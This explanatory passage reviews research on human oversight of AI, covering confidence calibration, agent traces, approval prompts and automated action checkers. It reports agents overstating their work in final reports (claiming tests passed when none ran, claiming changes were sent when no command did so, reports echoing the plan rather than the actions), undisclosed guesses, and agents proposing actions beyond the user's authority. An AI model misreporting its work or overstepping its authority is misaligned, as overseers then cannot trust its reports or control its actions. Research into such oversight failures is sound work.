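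Even well-calibrated confidence may not help overseers decide which answers to check. A system that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Confidence helps with this only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

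People may also respond differently to the same number. The AI in the 2024 chest X-ray study stated confidence levels from 65% to 94%. RSNA reports that when the AI's advice was correct, boxes were more helpful than similar cases only at high stated confidence for physicians outside radiology, and only at low stated confidence for radiologists. A confidence figure may encourage a novice to accept good advice but make no difference to an expert who would have accepted it anyway.

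Language models remain poorly calibrated in many ways, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). The paper argues that the usual measures miss much of the problem, especially in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

### Wording, tone and length

Most chatbot users never see a confidence score and have to infer the model's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They had 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

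The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so less well, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations.

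Steyvers and colleagues then varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People's estimates closely followed the stated confidence. They also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version). A long explanation may therefore make an overseer more likely to accept an answer without improving their ability to judge it.

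A confident tone can have a similar effect. Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "possibly" or "definitely" and "obvious". Among participants who read hedged reasoning, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 40.5% of those who read confident reasoning. Their stated trust in the system hardly differed, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the change. Both percentages are well below the average for flawed reasoning, so they appear to include reasoning without errors. Part of the drop may then be a fall in false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that the confident tone also made participants miss real errors.

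Wording helps people judge a model's answers when it varies with the model's actual confidence. Hedging every answer would be no better than sounding sure of every answer. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates of whether answers were correct were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

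Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, however, did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge and could only guess at an alternative. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A low-confidence warning is more useful to someone who can consult another source, such as a clerk who can hold a payment and phone the customer.

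## Records and summaries of what an AI agent did

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, so its overseer has a record of its work to review as well as the result. This record, which researchers call a trace, can include the agent's plan, a log of its actions, its stated reasons, screenshots, test results and summaries. A busy overseer may read only the last line, such as "Fixed the bug, all tests pass".

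### What the overseer sees

Magentic-UI, research software from Microsoft, shows most of these elements on one screen while an agent operates a web browser. The agent first writes a plan, which the user can edit. As the agent works, a column of text describes each action, and short summaries cover groups of actions. The screen also shows the browser beside this column, either live or in earlier screenshots. The agent's answer appears at the end. A coding agent's trace shows commands, test results and changed files instead of web pages.

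Software can record an agent's clicks and commands automatically, but the model writes the plan, the commentary and the final report. If the model misunderstands what it has done, the same mistake can appear in both the commentary and the report. A test result comes from running a program, although the agent may have written the test.

Most of an agent's full log doesn't help a reader check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 contained evidence that a reader would need. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and abandoned searches. Links to sources are shorter, but they don't always preserve the state of the page. If an agent looked for the cheapest apartment, a link may open the listings without the agent's filters, so the reader can't tell whether the agent searched the right town.

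Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers reviewed finished work, but they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it in real time. Watching takes up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefited from it.

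### The aquarium tickets

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, conducted three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One task was to find how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

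Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

Suppose the two-year-old enters free. With an adult price *a*, a youth price *y* and a total cost *p* for the passes,

$$\text{saving} = 4(2a + y) - p.$$

In a hypothetical example, adult tickets cost $40, the passes cost $300, and the agent guesses that a youth ticket costs $30, so it calculates a saving of $140. If a youth ticket really costs $20, the saving is $100. A report that gives only "$140" does not show that the youth price was a guess. The adult price, the pass price and the arithmetic can all be correct, so a user who checks the multiplication will find nothing wrong.

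The agent made other choices that the answer did not reveal. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, leaving unticked a box that the aquarium's website required residents to tick. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which listed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family did live in the state. Its assumption apparently depended on the layout of the website, although only the family could say where they lived.

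In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser cart had gained only two.

### What a final report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

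That figure is partly due to the method, which matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them accurately summarized 20 edits. Overseers also need reports to be short. The more worrying result is that the reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not developers later had to change the agent's code. The difference was 1.6 percentage points, too small for overseers to tell from it that a session had gone badly.

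About a third of the claims described outcomes, such as "All tests pass." In one session with that claim, the agent had searched the text of the test files but never run the tests. In another session, the agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command to do so.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' reports against the logs by hand, mostly to see whether a language model could do this checking. They found support for 36 claims and none for the other 63, but the model accepted 37 of those 63. The sample contained only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false in general. The model's errors suggest that adding a second model to verify a report may give an overseer another confident endorsement of the same mistake.

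When agents departed from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than what they had actually done. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show which statements were wrong. But an overseer who approved the plan would expect to read that the agent had followed it, and a report that resembles the plan can wrongly confirm that expectation.

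### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present a finished task:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design gave a short written account, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- The third design listed requirements, which had to be true for the answer to be right, and assumptions, which were choices the agent had made along the way.

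Participants could also open the full trace. They judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgments when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

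The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design came with different questions, so the errors shown with the requirements design may have been easier to spot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also scored the designs differently, accepting "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers shown with citations but to only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The ranking is a reason to test the requirements design further, but it doesn't measure how much that design helps.

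In their written reasons, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." For the aquarium task, looking up the prices, multiplying and subtracting is the right process even if one of the prices is a guess.

A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones come with a sensible-looking list of steps. Seeing such a list multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. A flowchart makes the list easier to follow but no better as evidence, and it can leave out the step that failed.

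A list of assumptions could make "estimated the youth price" visible to the user. One participant preferred the requirements design because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find". Others felt lost without the order of events, and participants opened the full trace more often with this design than with the other two. The researchers prepared all the displays by hand. Where the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, they marked it as met, so a check mark showed only what the agent had reported.

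### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

The third study added requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the user to the relevant text and a highlighted screenshot. Each requirement had a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

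| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

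The counts in the second and third rows follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. By these counts, the over-reliance rate was 46% with both interfaces, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer rejections of right answers.

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. The change in participants' confidence may matter more. With the original interface, they were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. A manager could have used the difference to catch some of the mistakes by sending the answers participants were less sure about to a second reviewer.

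Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green checks may have caused some of the extra confidence. One participant wrote that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all "make sense to me" and concluded that the result was correct. Participants could search the web, and many repeated the task themselves. This may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the interfaces, since a person who redoes the work depends less on the trace. Several said they would not put in this much effort in everyday life.

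Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different design. Their program selected the web pages behind an answer, reopened them with the agent's filters in place and highlighted the evidence. Fourteen participants each checked four answers this way and four with ordinary source links, and corrected any answer they thought was wrong. They had the agent's action log in both conditions. On tasks they got right, participants took an average of 130 seconds with the reopened pages and 168 with the links. When the agent was wrong, they gave the correct answer 68% of the time with the reopened pages and 61% with the links, a difference of two answers out of 28. Their average confidence over all tasks was 6.1 out of seven with the reopened pages and 4.8 with the links.

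Live pages still have an advantage over a summary because they let the user test the agent's work. A user who sees that the agent searched Highland Park instead of Detroit can type in the right city and get the right listings. But some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

### Code that passes its checks

Programmers often rely on automated tests to find mistakes. Like the absence of a mark on a mammogram, a passed test is reassuring only about the kinds of defect it can catch.

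Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when checks miss a defect in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six programmers used the agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect that the supplied checks missed for one, and had an obvious defect that made the checks fail for one. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

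Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

One task asked for each gym member's balance after charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should owe nothing, but the code would produce a balance of $50. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to try a refund or find the mistake by reading the code. The following table shows how far participants got across all the silent defects:

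| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand it. Parasuraman and Manzey had described both kinds of failure. The failure to produce evidence did not come from idleness, since participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. Referring to the tests and the required check, one participant explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

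Participants chose better things to check in the second round, though they did not check more often. They had already seen their first-round results, and one said this had suggested "a trap in the questions". People rarely get such a hint in ordinary work, so the second-round figure may be higher than it would be in a real office. The share of participants who caught a defect also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 caught the refund error, while only one of 12 caught code that merged back-to-back classes in the same room into a single booking.

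Self-described beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants who resolved a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading, so a count of clicks and keystrokes would be a poor measure of oversight.

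Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. The thoroughness rating was useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

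When an AI writes tests, someone also has to judge whether the tests are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A model wrote a check that tested the function's answer only when it was "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would pass.

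In their experiment, 86 programmers judged short checks of this kind. They correctly judged 74% of the correct checks and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. If the incorrect checks are treated as errors to reject, sensitivity (*d′*) is about 0.62, lower than the 0.75 for missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment. Adding an explanation did not help overall, and programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones.

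### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues used the obvious defects to examine whether one failure makes people check the next task more carefully. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of the 11 that were separated from the failure by a task with correct code.

A single success may be enough to restore a habit of light checking, which would fit the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. But only six people contributed to the second figure. The tasks also differed between the two sequences, although the result remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty (*p* = 0.02). Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one (39% and 40%). The result justifies an experiment that varies the gap deliberately,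 but it is too weak for a manager to predict how long an overseer will stay alert after a failure.

### When the agent chooses what the overseer sees

A trace shows an overseer the pages the agent opened and the files it read. It may be accurate and still omit a source that would have changed the answer. One participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

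Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this on web pages that each contained one of 16 manipulative designs, known as dark patterns. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others. While watching, they could stop the task if they disagreed with the agent.

People overseeing the agent avoided ten of the designs more often than people working alone and two less often. For the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation both ways. The five designs that people working alone avoided least often gave these results:

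| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from roughly a dozen people. Some of the improvement may be due to the agent, since Operator had paused to ask for confirmation on all five designs when Tang and colleagues tested it without an overseer. Participants also tended to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping counted as avoiding the manipulation, even if the participant had not seen it.

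Participants noticed slightly less manipulation when they oversaw the agent, reporting that they saw none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided the bags might be too small.

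The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching back and forth between them. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one of them assumed that it had picked the cheapest product. Working out the agent's reasons took attention away from the web page, where the manipulation was.

Sometimes the evidence an overseer needs is in the trace but missing from the summary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. A summary based on the agent's final beliefs would probably leave it out. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions, which would be false alarms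 for anyone searching the log.

### Small studies of older agents

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was too small to rule out a useful improvement in catching errors. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 28 percentage points, though it would change somewhat if judgments by the same person tend to be alike. An experiment would need about 160 judgments of wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 46% to 31%. The rise in confidence is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues also observed one with different people and a different design.

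The models in these studies were old by late 2026. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs by GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third. Zhang and colleagues used runs from agents that completed only about 40% of their benchmark tasks. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but they work for longer and produce more to read. Overseers who rarely find an error may check less, and the remaining errors may be harder to see. But a better agent might also state plainly that it had estimated a ticket price. None of these experiments shows which effect is larger.

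The model's age matters less for the silent defects because Dissanayake and colleagues planted them. Code that ignores refunds is wrong whichever model writes it. But the tasks were single functions with no real customers, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes seemed low. An overseer of a large program would have more reason to check the code, but also far more of it to search.

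## Repeated requests for approval

Overseers can also control an agent by approving its actions one at a time. Before running a command, a coding agent waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it, which can happen hundreds of times in a session. Nearly every request is harmless, each shows only a fragment of the work, and approving is the quickest way back to the task.

The rule from the maze experiments for when checking is worthwhile explains why people might stop reading requests. Suppose one command in 1,000 does damage that takes 20 hours to repair. If careful reading exposes half of the dangerous commands, it saves an average of 36 seconds per request, so 30 seconds of reading is just worthwhile. If the request shows so little that careful reading exposes only a tenth of them, the saving falls to about seven seconds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example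 of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software has long interrupted doctors in a similar way. When a doctor orders two drugs that can interact, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of these alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

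The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied much more, from 3.2% to over 90%. An override rate of 80% could therefore mean that doctors are correctly dismissing pointless alerts or that they are dismissing alerts they need. The reasons doctors enter rarely show which, since the most common are phrases like "Will monitor". *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several innocent explanations for an override, including a duplicate message and a known exception.

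Most potential drug interactions do no harm. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues found 37,229 potential interactions at five Australian hospitals, of which 200 harmed a patient. An alert for every potential interaction would have meant about 186 alerts per harmful one. Two of the hospitals introduced electronic records with interaction alerts, and three introduced them without alerts. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the rate of clinically relevant interactions.

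Doctors who see too many alerts are usually said to have "alert fatigue", but researchers seldom define the term. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found a working definition in only one of 22 reviews. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. They also describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. If doctors had just been tired of alerts, they should have overridden every type about equally often. They may instead have misjudged the drug-interaction alerts, and showing fewer of them wouldn't correct that.

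Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they failed to notice some alerts, skimmed others using mental shortcuts, and found some too much work to interpret. Reducing the number of alerts might help with the first two problems, while the last needs clearer wording.

### Trials of fewer and stronger alerts

Alerts change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and 58 reported better prescribing, though most of the studies were of poor quality. There is less evidence that alerts benefit patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled controlled studies and found no significant reduction in the harmful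 interactions the alerts targeted.

The best evidence for showing fewer alerts is a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, one of the studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed. The units switched, at randomly chosen times, to software that gave alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Doctors then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the result mixes the effects of removing pointless alerts and introducing useful ones.

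Hospitals can also rank alerts by consequence. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often three levels of alert stopped a prescription at one hospital:

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different prescribing problems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. It does show that reminders made up 42% of the alerts and had almost no effect.

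Forceful alerts can also cause harm. One trial in Bell and colleagues' review tried to stop doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic by using an alert that was almost impossible to override. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led to others stopping warfarin by mistake.

### Anthropic's approval data

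Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for a long time asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company announced "auto mode" as the new default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

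Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who coded in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. From the totals and the disagreements that Anthropic published, one can work out how often the two agreed:

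| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Adding the testers' review to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Other explanations for the figures

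The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved refusal. The experiment is much stronger evidence, because every tester saw a command that deserved refusal. With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is about two percentage points.

That rate could be higher or lower among programmers working on real projects. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command could do little damage in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual.

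The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect fatigue or a difference between the testers. Anthropic does not report assigning the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who approved everything quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless people from the start. Sessions of equal length with the dangerous prompt at a random position would separate the two explanations. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of programmers did say they had paid less attention to permission requests over time, though 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

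Plans and prompts differ in content as well as form. Reasonable people can disagree about the choices in a plan, and they can reject it to ask for a change before work begins. There is nothing to dispute in a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't establish that people read plans more carefully, though they may well do so. An experimenter could test this by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a separate prompt for others.

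Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have done so to suit the task. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode, so the percentages could differ even if the modes were equally safe.

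The company was arguing for its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the tester experiment. That figure matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account, gives both error rates for a previous version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic conceded there that the switch was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

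### Fewer decisions and clearer ones

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger decision, made when the overseer is thinking about the whole task. The overseer also tends to get more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the most detailed displays, such as plans and previews of file changes, accompany the rarer kinds of approval, while the most common prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

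A broad approval can seem to cover actions the overseer never considered. When Anthropic examined the earlier check's misses, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer could make the same mistake when reviewing a plan.

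Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

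| | Every action | Model screens first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules did worst because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan could not determine why they approved more than the other groups did, but having set rules may have made them feel protected. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

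Even the group with rules blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two experiments can't be compared directly because Yan's participants had no other work to do, saw at most 18 prompts, and might have wanted some of the extras. But the prompts they saw described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. It is easier to object to "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" than to spot the danger in a line of code.

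Programmers' rules can also be far broader than they look. According to Anthropic, 43% of active command-line users had a rule that in practice allows almost anything, such as one allowing any Python program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 incident reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts with too little information for the user.

### Screening requests automatically

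*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automatic reviewer over which users had little or no control. A middle option is for a model to approve the safe requests and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this by treating attention as a limited resource. A person may read every request when there are only five, but may approve a malicious action by reflex when it is the three-hundredth request.

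Let *p* be the share of dangerous requests that the screen sends to the person, and *h* the share of those that the person rejects. Then

$$\text{share of dangerous requests stopped} = p \times h.$$

Without a screen, the person sees every dangerous request (*p* is 1) but may reject few of them (*h* is low). If fatigue caused the entire fall in rejections in Anthropic's experiment, a person who sees few prompts rejects 17% of dangerous commands and one who sees many rejects 5%. The screen would then improve safety if it passed on more than 29% of the dangerous requests (0.05 divided by 0.17). Even if it passed on all of them, the person would approve 83%, which is a reason to have the screen block the clearest dangers outright.

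The calculation assumes that people are as careful with a screen as they would be with few prompts and no screen. But they might assume that the model has already dealt with anything serious, much as radiologists were reassured by an unmarked mammogram. Yan's experiment is a limited test of this. The screen referred every unrequested action, yet people approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gave no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

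Screens can also miss actions that are harmful only because of facts the model doesn't have. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of actions that exceeded the user's authority in this way. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because the commands behind that figure were clearly dangerous, whereas here the user had asked the agent to delete old files.

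Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for instance that the agent could delete only the user's own files, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
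|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed as many forbidden actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the cases sent for closer review, and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

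When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated in one sentence at the start, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. This prevented requests that a person or a checker might have wrongly approved later. But Yang and colleagues wrote those sentences from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the colleague's files before the agent found them, so a request to delete files still needs to show whose they are.

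## Designing and testing a review screen for an AI agent

A request to pay a supplier can leave out as much as a request to delete files. Suppose an agent checks invoices against a company's orders and prepares payments, and an accounts clerk decides whether to release each one. The agent reports on one invoice: "Invoice matches purchase order. Ready to pay £18,400." The invoice does match the order, which was for 400 boxes at £46 each. But only 360 boxes arrived, and the invoice names a different bank account from the supplier's usual one. A clerk who sees only the agent's report and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject", has no reason to reject the payment.

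### Building the screen for one payment

A fuller screen for this invoice could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | Send £18,400 to the account ending 9026 today. The bank cannot recall the payment. |
| Company records | Ordered: 400 boxes. Received: 360 boxes. Account on file: ends 4471. |
| Agent's assumption | The other 40 boxes will arrive later. |
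| Conflicts and gaps | The account differs from the one on file. 40 boxes are missing. Nobody has recorded a call to the supplier about the new account. |
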